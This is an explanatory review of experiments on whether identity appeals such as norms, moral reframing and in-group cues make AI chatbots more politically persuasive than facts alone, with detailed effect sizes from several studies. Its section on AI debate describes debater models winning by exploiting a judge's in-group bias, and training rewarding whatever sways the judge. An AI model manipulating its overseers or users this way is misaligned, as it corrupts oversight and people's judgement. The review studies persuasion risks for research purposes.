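# Do identity appeals make language models more persuasive than information alone?

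## What is an identity appeal, and how can an experiment separate it from information?

An identity appeal tries to persuade through who the listener is, or which group they belong to, rather than through reasons about the issue. For example, a politician might open a speech on farm subsidies by mentioning a childhood on a farm. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make identity appeals too, and they can also supply relevant facts for as long as the listener keeps typing. In experiments, some with tens of thousands of participants, researchers have had models argue with people about politics and measured how much people's opinions changed. These experiments are the main evidence on whether an identity appeal adds anything to facts and arguments. They need careful reading because "identity" covers several techniques and studies differ in what they compare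 an identity appeal with.

### How a persuasion experiment works

Most of the experiments share a design. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used it with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom:

1. Each participant receives a political issue at random, rates their agreement with statements about it on a scale from 0 to 100, and explains their view in a text box.
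2. Software assigns the participant at random to a treatment group or a control group. In the treatment group, the model has instructions to argue for a particular position. The control group has no persuasive conversation.
3. Participant and model exchange messages for two to ten turns. The average conversation in this study lasted seven turns and nine minutes.
4. The participant rates the same statements again.
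5. The researchers subtract the control group's average final opinion from the treatment group's.

Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, so any later difference between them comes from the conversation. The study needs a control group because people's answers change even when nobody argues with them. For example, someone who has just written out their reasons may give a different number the second time. Some studies give the control group a chatbot as well. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), the control group's chatbot discussed neutral subjects such as recycling or fluoride.

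The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average minus the control group's, measured in percentage points (pp). If the treatment group ends at an average of 58 and the control group at 50, the effect is 8pp. The same effect could come from everyone shifting by 8 points or from one person in ten shifting by 80. Percentage points also differ from percentages. If one technique has an effect of 8pp and another has an effect of 10pp, the second is ahead by 2pp, which is also "25% more persuasive". Papers report both figures, though the percentage sounds more impressive.

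Repeating the same experiment with different people would give a slightly different number. Researchers therefore report a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of every 100 repetitions. An estimate of 2pp is good evidence of a real effect if its interval runs from 1 to 3, but is compatible with no effect if the interval runs from −1 to 5. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many people. In the study of 76,977 people, the intervals for differences between persuasion techniques extend about half a point either side of the estimate, and a study of a few hundred people cannot be nearly that precise.

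To compare techniques, researchers also randomise the model's instructions. Some participants talk to a model told to present facts and evidence, and others talk to a model told to show that similar people agree. This makes the comparison fair, but the instructions only partly control what the model says. A model told to talk about what other people think may still cite statistics, so some researchers also count the fact-checkable claims in each transcript. These are statements that someone could check, whether or not they are true. Information density is the number of these claims a persuader makes in one conversation.

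### Five kinds of identity appeal

Suppose a council plans to close one of a town's two hospitals, and a model must persuade a local nurse to oppose the closure. The dialogue below is invented.

A *norms appeal* is a claim that other people, especially those similar or important to the listener, hold the position. An example is "Nearly everyone on your ward wants both hospitals kept open."

*Moral reframing* argues for the position in terms of moral values the listener already holds. For a nurse who prizes loyalty, the model might write, "This town has always looked after its own, and closing St Mary's would break faith with it." For a nurse who cares most about fairness, it would defend the hospital by appealing to equal treatment.

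*Personalisation* means giving the model data about the listener, such as party, age or stated reasons, so that it can tailor its message. It becomes an identity appeal when the tailoring relies on group traits, as in "As a nurse and a parent, you'll see this differently from the accountants on the council." Tailoring can also give the listener a good reason about the issue itself. For example, a model that knows where the nurse lives could point out that the drive to the remaining hospital takes forty minutes.

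A *source cue* is information about who is speaking rather than what they say, such as "I'm an assistant built by the nurses' union." Experimenters usually place the cue outside the conversation. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), DiGiuseppe and Robison kept the chatbot and its instructions the same but warned some participants beforehand that it was biased against their party. In *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026), US adults talked to a model presented as American or Chinese.

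The last kind is *labelling* the listener as a certain sort of person, which need not involve a group: "You're someone who acts when patients are at risk, and most people only worry." Hackenburg and colleagues included a version of this in their 2026 study, where they instructed models to build up participants' view of themselves as people who turn values into action.

In-group signalling is a narrower term that covers only some of the items in this list. It means an identity appeal in which the speaker shows or implies that it or its position belongs to the listener's own group. The lines about the ward and the union both do this if the listener is a nurse, but the label does not.

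Real sentences are often harder to sort into identity appeals and information, because the same sentence can work differently for different readers. "Most nurses oppose this" is a factual claim that a survey could check, so a count of fact-checkable claims in the transcript would include it. For a nurse, it is also a group cue, because it tells her where her own group stands. A retired accountant with no ties to nursing may read it as expert testimony, since nurses know hospitals.

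Some psychologists would go further and deny that the two can be separated. In John Turner and colleagues' self-categorisation theory, disagreeing with a fellow group member makes a person unsure of their own view, and one way to resolve the doubt is to move towards the group. On this account, people work out what is correct partly from the group's opinion, so it makes little sense to ask whether a nurse changed their view because of the information or because of the group.

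An experimenter could tell some nurses "Most nurses oppose this" and others "Most pharmacists oppose this", with a genuine survey behind each statement. Each makes one checkable claim about a health profession. If the nurses' opinions shift more when the statement is about nurses, identity is a natural explanation, but they might also think that nurses know more about hospitals than pharmacists do. Naming a group with no special knowledge of the subject, such as supporters of the listener's political party, would make a cleaner test.

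### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

The most common comparison replaces information with identity appeals. One group talks to a model that argues from facts, another to a model that argues from values or norms, and the researchers measure which group's views change more. This is useful to a campaigner who must pick one set of instructions. But in a nine-minute conversation, a model that talks about what people's neighbours think will usually present less evidence. If the identity version persuades people less, that may be entirely because it gave them fewer facts.

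A study of *identity on top of information* gives both groups the same facts and adds an identity appeal for one of them, so any difference in persuasion between the groups is due to adding the appeal.

Research on tailored messages often compares a matched identity appeal with a mismatched one, such as an argument built on conservative values and shown to liberals. The matched message tends to persuade more, but Joyal-Desmarais, Rothman and Snyder (2025) point out in *Achieving persuasion or avoiding resistance* that the same gap would appear if matching did nothing and mismatching put people off. They separate messages that support a person's motives, messages that conflict with them, and neutral messages that do neither. In their experiment with 1,101 American adults, politically mismatched messages reduced persuasion more than matched ones increased it. A persuader could have avoided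 that loss with a neutral message, without knowing anything about the audience.

The question is whether adding an identity appeal to information makes a model more persuasive than information alone. Comparing matched with mismatched appeals can't answer this, because no condition presents facts without an identity appeal. Comparing an identity appeal with information does include that condition, but it adds the appeal and removes the information at the same time. It also tests a choice that someone using a capable model to persuade seldom faces, since the model can use both in the same reply.

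A proper test of this would have four groups in a two-by-two layout. Each letter stands for the persuasive effect in one group, measured against a control group that chats about something unrelated.

| | No identity appeal | Identity appeal |
|---|---|---|
| **No facts or evidence** | A | C |
| **Facts and evidence** | B | D |

D − B answers the question because it measures what identity appeals add to information. C − B compares identity appeals alone with information alone, and it can have the opposite sign. Suppose A is 3pp, B is 9pp, C is 5pp and D is 10pp. Identity appeals alone are then 4pp less persuasive than information alone, yet adding them to information still gains 1pp. The four groups also show whether identity and information interfere with each other, through (D − B) − (C − A). With these invented numbers the result is −1pp, because identity appeals add 2pp without information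 and only 1pp with it.

Such an experiment is difficult to run with a live model because the model has to make the same factual case in B and D, but its replies vary and the identity appeal leaves less room for facts. Researchers could supply a fixed list of facts and count the claims afterwards to check that the groups match. If final opinions, after adjustment for the first rating, have a standard deviation of 20 points, then an 80% chance of detecting a 1pp gap between B and D requires roughly 6,300 participants in each of those two groups. Detecting a 1pp interference effect requires about twice as many in each of the four groups. A smaller study may therefore find "no significant difference" because it had too few participants to detect one.

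Political scientists have run a two-by-two of this kind with messages written in advance. *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, is a survey experiment covering 24 policy issues and 48 messages. More than 5,000 Americans who had voted for Donald Trump or Joe Biden saw their party leader's position on an issue, a message with arguments and evidence against that position, both, or neither. In MIT's *Have we become too partisan to be swayed*, Rand and Tappin report that the leader's position and the arguments moved opinion in opposite directions, and that the arguments moved people about as far whether or not they knew their leader's position. This is encouraging for the method, since the effects of the group cue and the evidence behaved as if they were separate and could be added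 together. It does not settle D − B for language models, because the cue always opposed the arguments in this experiment, whereas a persuader would want the cue to support them.

### Why researchers expected identity appeals to work

The expectation comes largely from social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner formulated in the 1970s and 1980s. The theory starts from the idea that people get part of their sense of self from the groups they belong to, such as a nation, a religion or a profession. People like to act consistently with that self-image. If a message presents an action as what members of their group do, refusing slightly harms their self-image, and agreeing feels less like giving in to an outsider.

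Dennis, Moravec and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of the Effectiveness of Identity-Based Public Health Announcements*, tested identity appeals for COVID-19 guidelines in July 2020. Their 292 American participants first answered questions about how strongly they identified as Christian and how much the country's economy mattered to them. Each then read two announcements of about 100 words, one on wearing a mask and one on staying at home. One announcement was a plain notice from the US Public Health Service. The other appealed to whichever identity the participant held more strongly. The Christian version carried the name of the Chaplain of the US Senate and replaced one sentence with one beginning "We have a Christian duty to love our neighbors". After each announcement, participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to comply.

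Dennis and colleagues estimated that likely compliance with the Christian version was 12.74 points higher among readers with a matching identity than among mismatched readers, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 22.6. The interval is wide partly because only 55 people read a matched Christian announcement. The statistical model has one term for the Christian version whoever reads it, estimated at −6.86, and a further term for readers who match, estimated at +12.74. A matched reader's gain over the plain notice is the sum of the two, about 5.9 points. For the economic version, the gap between matched and mismatched readers was 6.77 points, and the matched reader's gain over the plain notice was about 3.2. The negative terms are uncertain (p = 0.10 for each), so the true gains over a plain notice could be larger or smaller than these sums.

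The experiment also changed the source and the sentence together, so it can't show whether the chaplain or the appeal to Christian duty affected readers. Experimenters can randomly assign announcements but not readers' religions, so the matched and mismatched readers were already different kinds of people. And the outcome was what people said they would do, not what they did. Still, the result was a fair reason to think that a dozen well-chosen words could matter, and a language model can choose such words for each listener.

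### AI debate

The question also matters for AI debate, a proposed method of overseeing AI systems. Two systems argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge decides between them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the method for questions too difficult for a person to judge unaided. Both systems see the question and state an answer, then take turns making short statements, and the judge picks the one that gave the most true and useful information. The judge is a person or, in some of the experiments in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a weaker AI model. Training rewards winning, and one system's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that is right, the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly, and a judge can reach correct answers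 they could not have found alone.

Group loyalty would break that link between winning and being right. A debater with the wrong answer can present itself as a member of the judge's group just as easily as a debater with the right one, and its opponent has no false statement about the question to refute. The opponent can object to the tactic, and Irving and colleagues suggest instructing judges to punish misleading behaviour once the other side exposes it, but a loyal judge may not mind the appeal. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), by Irving and Amanda Askell, lists in-group bias among the human weaknesses that oversight has to cope with, and says debate could amplify a weak judge's biases as well as a strong judge's reasoning. Training makes this worse, because models may earn rewards for exploiting whatever sways the judge apart from correctness, as *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised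 by Cognitive Biases* (2026), by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, notes.

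## Do appeals to values and group norms persuade better than facts?

Facts persuaded better than appeals to values or group norms in what was then the largest study of AI persuasion, with 76,977 participants. Hackenburg and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025) gave language models eight strategies, and the one built on facts and evidence moved opinions most. Telling people that others agreed worked about as well as having no set strategy, and appealing to their moral values worked slightly worse. Identity appeals may be weak, or the models may have used them in place of facts. The instructions and transcripts provide some evidence about which explanation is right.

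### The eight strategies

The study consists of three experiments run between December 2024 and May 2025. They used 19 models, from small ones that run on a laptop to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were among the most capable at the time. The models argued for 707 positions on British political issues, so the results don't depend on a few topics. The figure of 76,977 counts participations by 42,357 people, many of whom took part in more than one experiment.

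Software randomly assigned each persuasive conversation one of eight prompts, which are the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts. The basic prompt asked the model to be as persuasive as possible without naming a strategy, so it serves as the benchmark for the other seven.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Persuasive effect compared with the basic prompt (pp) | 95% interval |
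|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence | +2.29 | 1.84 to 2.75 |
| Mega | Read descriptions of the other strategies and use any or none of them | +1.37 | 0.92 to 1.81 |
| Debate | Combine rhetorical techniques found in UK parliamentary debates | +1.26 | 0.81 to 1.71 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree, especially similar or important people | +0.04 | −0.41 to 0.49 |
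| Storytelling | Share personal experiences and build a compelling narrative | −0.02 | −0.47 to 0.43 |
| Moral reframing | Connect the position to the listener's core moral values | −0.78 | −1.23 to −0.33 |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out and listen to the person's views before arguing | −1.53 | −1.96 to −1.10 |

Hackenburg and colleagues give the first two intervals in their article. The others follow from the standard errors in their supplement.

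The norms prompt is the closest of the eight to in-group signalling, but it covers more than the listener's own group. A model could also follow it by saying that leading doctors support a policy, which relies on authority, or that 60% of the public does, from which the listener can infer little about any narrower group they belong to. A weak result for the norms prompt is therefore evidence about a mixture of appeals, only some of which concern the listener's own group.

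### The results

The information prompt moved opinions by 10.60pp on average, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34pp. (The table lists the difference as 2.29pp rather than 2.26pp because Hackenburg and colleagues estimated it separately.) The mega prompt was the second most persuasive, moving opinions by almost one percentage point less than the information prompt.

The estimate for norms is close to zero and fairly precise, with an interval that allows a gain of only about half a percentage point over the basic prompt. Moral reframing did worse than the basic prompt, by more than chance would plausibly explain. Both strategies still persuaded people. Applying the estimated differences to the basic prompt's 8.34pp effect suggests that models using moral reframing moved opinions by about 7.6pp and models using norms by about 8.4pp.

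The information prompt had the largest effect in three of the four sets of results that Hackenburg and colleagues report. The exception was the first of two conversations in the first experiment, where the debate prompt had the largest effect, at +1.97pp, compared with +1.41pp for the information prompt. That conversation covered only ten issues and included many small models.

The norms prompt was 0.2 to 0.5pp ahead of the basic prompt in three of the four sets of results, but none of these leads was distinguishable from zero. In the third experiment, which used only commercial models such as GPT-4.5, it fell 0.91pp behind. That difference is barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and one result out of four could easily look unusual by chance. Moral reframing also had its worst result in that experiment, at −1.82pp, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

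### Were the appeals weak, or were facts missing?

A lack of facts could plausibly explain why moral reframing persuaded less. In the third experiment, models with this prompt made about 2 fact-checkable claims per conversation, compared with 4 with the basic prompt and 22 with the information prompt. The gap between moral reframing and information therefore corresponds to C − B in the previous section's table, because moral reframing adds an identity appeal and removes most of the facts. The comparison with the basic prompt has the same problem, since moral reframing cut the number of claims by between a third and a half in every set of results. A loss of 0.78pp is what one might expect if appeals to values were harmless, or even mildly helpful, and having fewer claims made the models less persuasive.

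Models with the norms prompt, by contrast, made roughly two to three times as many claims as models with the basic prompt, so a shortage of claims can't explain why they did no better. In the third experiment, models made about 13 claims per conversation with the debate prompt and 12 with the norms prompt, yet people who talked to models with the debate prompt ended up 2.1 percentage points closer to the model's position than people who talked to models with the norms prompt.

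There are at least two possible explanations. Many of the claims in these conversations may have been of little use, since a claim such as "Most people in your area agree" contains no information about the policy itself. Or the conversations may have contained useful facts, but the talk of what others think put people off and cancelled the benefit. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, but in either case talking about who agrees was a poor use of the conversation.

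The information prompt included a request for facts but also discouraged emotional appeals, one of the main alternatives. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reused the prompt and printed it in full. The prompt casts the model as a canvasser who cites specific studies, corrects misconceptions and looks for facts the listener is unlikely to know. It also includes the instruction to "focus on building a logical case rather than using emotional appeals". It is therefore a good approximation to facts alone (B), but its success is not direct evidence about facts with an identity appeal added (D).

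The basic prompt is also an imperfect baseline, because a model told to be as persuasive as possible can mention fairness, family or what the neighbours think. The norms and moral reframing estimates therefore measure the effect of relying more heavily on an appeal the model may already be using.

The mega prompt comes nearest to a combined test, because it let models use facts and identity appeals in the same conversation. It was 0.92pp less persuasive than the information prompt, but this difference is not an estimate of D − B and doesn't show that adding identity appeals to information backfires. The models chose which of the available strategies to use, so some conversations may have contained no identity appeal. The facts were not held constant either, because the models made far fewer claims with the mega prompt, about 12 per conversation in the third experiment against 22 with the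 information prompt. The result does suggest that models of early 2025 were poor at selecting the most persuasive strategy, since they could have used the information strategy more and would have been more persuasive if they had.

### Did the models carry out the identity prompts well?

A weak result for moral reframing would mean little if the models had barely attempted it, so Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the models used their assigned strategies. They had GPT-4o score a random sample of 1,000 conversations from 0 to 100 for the presence of each strategy. For each prompt, the strategy the model was supposed to use got the highest average score. They did not compare these scores with human ratings, and they warn that using one AI to grade another is somewhat circular and that readers should treat the estimates with caution.

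Even with perfect grading, the scores would measure only whether a strategy was present, not how skilfully the model used it. Both identity strategies depend on information about the listener. In about half of the conversations, the model began with no information about the participant. In the other half of the first experiment's conversations, it received only the participant's initial rating and written reasons, not their age, party or occupation. The model can ask about someone's values or guess them from their replies, but either takes up part of a short conversation. Likewise, it has to find out that a participant is a nurse before it can appeal to what other nurses think.

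The speaker may matter too. Consent forms told participants that they might talk to an AI. A neighbour who says "we all feel this way round here" is part of the "we", while a chatbot can only report the view of a group to which it doesn't belong. The storytelling prompt similarly called for personal experiences, which a chatbot doesn't have. Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that psychological strategies may work less well when people see AI as less empathic than a human. They therefore conclude only that these strategies were less effective as the models carried them out, not that they are less effective in general.

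Within that limit, the result counts against a strong version of the theory of politically motivated reasoning, which holds that people judge political evidence by whether it suits their group. If that were so, a persuader should do better by appealing to identity than by presenting many facts. Among these participants, facts worked well, and a generic appeal to what other people think did not detectably improve on the basic prompt. The result does not rule out a weaker version, in which a well-aimed identity appeal would help if the persuader knew the listener and kept the facts.

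### Newer models gave a less tidy answer

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison between facts and no set strategy with seven models from 2025. They ran two experiments, in August and November of that year, with 19,145 participants in total. The experiments covered only two issues, both from US politics: whether to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour, and whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for the lower tuition fees that state colleges charge residents. In August the chatbots argued for the tuition policy and against the wage rise. In November they argued against the participant's initial view.

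Each chatbot received either the information prompt or a plain prompt that asked it to persuade but gave no advice on how. Participants then rated their agreement on a five-point scale. Chen and colleagues focus on whether that rating put the participant on the chatbot's side, and compare chatbot conversations with a placebo such as an unrelated video. An effect of 20 in the first two columns of figures below means that the conversation raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 20 percentage points. These figures are not comparable with average movement on a 0 to 100 scale.

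| Model | Extra share on the chatbot's side, plain prompt (pp) | Same, information prompt (pp) | Movement on the five-point scale, plain prompt | Same, information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 | 0.56 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| *November 2025* | | | | |
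| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Averaged over models, the information prompt had no clear advantage over the plain one. In November, for example, the effect on the minimum wage was 14.0pp with the information prompt and 13.7pp with the plain one, while on tuition fees it was 15.8pp and 18.4pp. Chen and colleagues conclude that the value of the information prompt depends on the model. It made Claude and Grok more persuasive and GPT less persuasive, and had mixed results for Gemini.

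Most of the individual gaps are uncertain. In August, the margin of error on each difference in the yes-or-no outcome is about 3 points either way, so the gains for Claude, Gemini and Grok could be noise, and only the fall for GPT-4.1 is larger than the margin. On the full five-point scale, which keeps more of the detail in people's answers, the information prompt has the higher estimate for every model except the two GPTs, in both experiments. GPT-5 is a large exception. It was less persuasive with the information prompt on both issues and in both directions, and with the plain prompt it had the highest estimate of any model in the November experiment.

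Some of the disagreement with the earlier study may come from the prompts. The plain prompt asked for concise replies, while the information prompt did not and also told the model to hide its aim of persuading. Comparing the two prompts tests all these differences at once, and different models may respond to different ones. Two much-discussed issues are also a narrow sample compared with 707. Together, the results suggest that asking for facts usually helps but doesn't always, and that a model can be very persuasive without many explicit facts.

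### What the information prompt did to moral appeals

GPT-5 may have done so well with the plain prompt because it appealed to people's values. Chen and colleagues examined this using the 4,790 conversations from November. GPT-5 mini read batches of conversations and proposed strategies that might explain why some chatbots persuaded more than others, which produced a list of ten. GPT-5.2 then rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on each strategy. A research assistant rated 100 of the conversations by hand, and these ratings correlated with the model's at 0.88 for the use of sources and numbers but only 0.56 for appeals to morals and values.

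The information prompt reduced the rating for moral and value appeals in all four models:

- Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 3.4 to 2.6.
- Grok 4 went from 3.2 to 2.6.
- Gemini 3 went from 3.0 to 2.3.
- GPT-5 went from 3.0 to 2.2.

Ratings for named sources and numbers moved the other way, from around 2 to between 4.0 and 4.8. Each chatbot was assigned its prompt at random, so the prompt caused these shifts. They confirm the suspicion about the earlier study, because models given no strategy already use a moderate amount of moral language and use less of it when asked for facts. In both studies, the information prompt changed other features of the text besides adding facts.

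The loss of moral language does not explain GPT-5's decline well, because Claude lost almost as much of it and became more persuasive. With the information prompt, GPT-5 also asked participants fewer questions about themselves, hedged more and made fewer calls to action, such as suggesting that they contact a representative.

Chen and colleagues also found that each extra point on the rating for moral appeals was associated with an additional 0.04 points of opinion change on the five-point scale (interval 0.01 to 0.07), or about 1% of the scale's range. The corresponding figure was 0.01 for sources and numbers, which was indistinguishable from zero, and 0.38 for calls to action.

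These figures can't be read as causal effects, because the chatbots chose their strategies during the conversation, partly in response to the participant. In one published transcript, the chatbot says it is glad that the two of them agree and then urges the participant to write to their representatives, so the agreement came before the call to action. A chatbot may likewise appeal to fairness after a participant has raised it and seems receptive. The small positive figure for moral appeals is compatible with a small benefit or none. None of the ten strategies concerns group membership or what other people think, so the ratings provide no evidence about in-group signalling.

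### Shared values in human arguments

Research on arguments between people is more favorable to appeals to values. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Persuasion in Online Conversations Is Associated with Alignment in Expressed Human Values*, studied ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. When a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster awards it a "delta", so the forum keeps a public record of successful persuasion. The data include 10,181 posts on social, moral and political subjects from 2013 to 2015, well before chatbots like these existed.

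Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh used GPT-4o-mini to label each comment for 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, such as achievement and concern for others. They measured how far the two people in an exchange disagreed, counting only values that both had brought up. For example, if both brought up five values, agreed on four, and took opposite sides on the fifth, their misalignment would be 0.2. For one analysis, they sampled 135 posts that each had at least one exchange that earned a delta and at least one that did not. They measured misalignment after the first reply and again at the end of the exchange.

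Commenters who persuaded the poster tended to have values close to the poster's before the exchange, and the values the two expressed moved closer together as they talked. These commenters also stayed close to the values they usually expressed elsewhere.

This can't show that appealing to someone's values persuades them. Commenters choose which posts to answer, and people with similar values may be easier to convince however an argument is worded. Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh treat this selection as an alternative explanation to commenters reframing their arguments to suit the poster, and they find signs of both. Persuasion could also produce the growing alignment, because the final measure includes the poster's own later comments, and a poster who has just changed their mind may start to endorse the values behind the winning argument. Exchanges that earned a delta were also longer and contained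 more values, and a longer exchange has room for more facts. The analysis doesn't adjust for length, on the reasonable ground that length may be part of how alignment develops.

Vuyyuru and Jahanbakhsh cite experimental support for moral reframing between humans from Jan Voelkel and Robb Willer, who found that conservatives and moderates gave more support to a left-wing economic programme when the case for it rested on patriotism, family and tradition. That experiment and the forum data don't necessarily conflict with the poor result for moral reframing in language models. Commenters on ChangeMyView could appeal to a poster's values and still use as many facts as they liked, whereas the models dropped a third or more of their claims when they switched to moral reframing. Sharing values is also different from sharing a group. Schwartz's theory treats values as priorities that vary between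 individuals, including supporters of the same party, so a commenter can argue from a poster's values without suggesting that they are on the same side.

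## Is it the number of claims that persuades?

In the *Science* study, the number of fact-checkable claims a model made was the strongest predictor of how far it moved opinions. Two other sets of experiments also suggest that information matters. Models lost more than half of their effect on voters' preferences when researchers banned them from using facts, and they lost their lead over elite debaters when researchers made them write short messages slowly. But none of these experiments varied only the number of claims, and researchers don't know why more claims would be more persuasive. One possible explanation is that a large number of facts works as a mental shortcut, just as an appeal to the listener's group does.

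### Counting claims and checking them

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract every fact-checkable claim from the AI's side of more than 91,000 conversations. This produced 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, or between five and six per conversation. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100.

To test this method, two professional fact-checkers did the same work by hand on 198 messages. Their counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87 and their accuracy ratings at 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. This is reassuring, but the messages all came from one version of GPT-4o. The researchers also chose them so that the counts were evenly spread from 0 to 10, which tends to produce a higher correlation than a random sample would.

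The count gives every claim the same weight. In the hospital example, "St Mary's opened in 1931" counts as much as "the closure would add forty minutes to ambulance journeys". The count also includes identity appeals that can be checked, such as "Most nurses oppose this".

### What the three estimates mean

In the best-known estimate, each extra claim was associated with 0.30pp more persuasion, with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the average number of claims the models made and participants' average attitude afterwards for each of the eight prompts in each of their four sets of results. They then estimated the slope of the line relating the two averages.

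The second estimate is a correlation of 0.76 between claims and persuasion, which measures how closely the prompts fit a straight line. Its interval runs from 0.05 to 0.99, so the data are compatible with anything from hardly any relationship to an almost perfect fit. The interval is wide largely because each set of results contains only eight prompts, so one or two that don't fit the line, such as the norms prompt, can change the correlation a lot. The slope has a narrower interval because it measures how steep the line is instead, and comes from a separate statistical model.

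The third estimate is that information density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, each a combination of study, model, training method, prompt and personalisation. The researchers used machine learning to predict the average number of claims in each condition, then tested how well those predictions accounted for people's final opinions. They compared the result with a floor, which used only initial opinions and the study a person took part in, and a ceiling, which added direct predictions of how much each condition changed minds. Predicted claim counts covered 44% of the distance from floor to ceiling, or 75% among models that had only been through a commercial developer's own training. Most of the variation in how much individuals changed their minds lies between people in the same condition, so claims don't explain 44% of that variation.

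None of these estimates proves that claims cause persuasion, because the researchers randomised the prompts, not the number of claims. The slope would be a causal effect only if prompts influenced opinions solely through the number of claims. They don't, since the debate prompt was more persuasive than the norms prompt with almost the same number of claims.

The results for reward models raise a similar doubt. A reward model predicts which reply will persuade most, and Hackenburg and colleagues used one to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.32pp and added 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30pp each, the extra claims would account for only about 0.35pp, or 15% of the gain, although the paper presents them as further evidence that information drives persuasion. The reward model must have chosen replies that were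 more persuasive for other reasons, which the experiment doesn't identify.

### Banning facts

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues ran a more direct test in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, December 2025), instructing some models to be respectful and use facts and others to persuade without facts. They ran it before the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. Participants rated their preference between the two leading candidates from 0 to 100 and named the policy issue that mattered most to them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for one of the candidates, chosen at random.

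The effects in this study are differences between people who talked to models arguing opposite sides, not differences from a control group. If the two sides are equally persuasive, a gap of 10 points means each moved people by about 5 points.

| | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the two sides, facts allowed | 10.05 (7.52 to 12.57) | 9.94 (6.68 to 13.20) |
| Reduction when models could not use facts | 5.88 (2.46 to 9.31) | 7.74 (3.71 to 11.77) |
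| Gap that remained | 4.17 | 2.20 |

Without facts, the models lost 59% of their effect in Canada and 78% in Poland. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, found a gap of only 2.88 points between models arguing for Kamala Harris and for Donald Trump. That experiment did not test models without facts.

The results for voting intentions are less consistent. In Canada, models arguing for Pierre Poilievre raised the share of people who said they would vote for him by 9.8pp when they could use facts and 2.9pp when they couldn't. The reduction for Mark Carney was smaller and could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In Poland, banning facts made no significant difference to first-round voting intentions.

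Besides banning facts, the prompt told models not to use "rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking" or any other strategy based on reasons. In the published peer reviews of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, one referee called this "extremely lobotomizing" and asked to see what the models had written. The examples are fluent but vague. One compares Carney to a seasoned captain steering a ship through turbulent waters, then to a skilled gardener who keeps the economy healthy. In their reply, the researchers say that the prompt almost eliminated facts and evidence but also sharply reduced attempts to answer objections and to make people think. The experiment therefore shows that facts and reasoning together matter a great deal, but not how much of the effect is due to facts alone.

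Lin and colleagues also had two language models score each conversation for 27 persuasion strategies (0 for absent, 0.5 for partly present, 1 for fully present). Some of these are identity appeals. "Build rapport" includes pointing out shared values, and "social influence" includes telling people that others in their social groups agree. When models couldn't use facts, they told more stories, built more rapport and tried harder to create enthusiasm, but this didn't make up for the missing facts and arguments. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2025) points out, so friendliness may have looked like a tactic. Like the moral reframing prompt, the ban on facts replaced information with other appeals, so it doesn't test what rapport would add to a conversation that still included facts.

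In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) also use the strategy scores to predict persuasion. They report that supplying facts was among the strongest predictors, while emotional appeals and explicit calls to vote were rarer and less persuasive. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the ban because the models chose their strategies during the conversation, and the researchers label the analysis post hoc, meaning they had not committed to it in advance. The definition of "evidence and facts" also includes framing the evidence in terms of values, so a high score for facts may partly reflect an appeal to what the listener cares about.

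As referees of the paper, Vargiu and Nai asked whether the models were polite and factual only because the prompt told them to be. The researchers tested this in Poland with a prompt that gave no advice on how to persuade. The models used similar strategies, but told fewer stories, and were about as persuasive. The difference was a loss of 1.82 points, with an interval from a loss of 6.31 to a gain of 2.68. Models seem to rely on facts by default, at least when they argue about candidates.

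### Making the AI write like a person

Another approach is to leave the instructions alone and limit how much the model can say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) did this when comparing AI with skilled human persuaders in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The first three of its four studies measured opinions on ten British policy issues, in 16,088 text conversations with 4,055 people. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or a model. All the models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, used the information prompt from the *Science* study.

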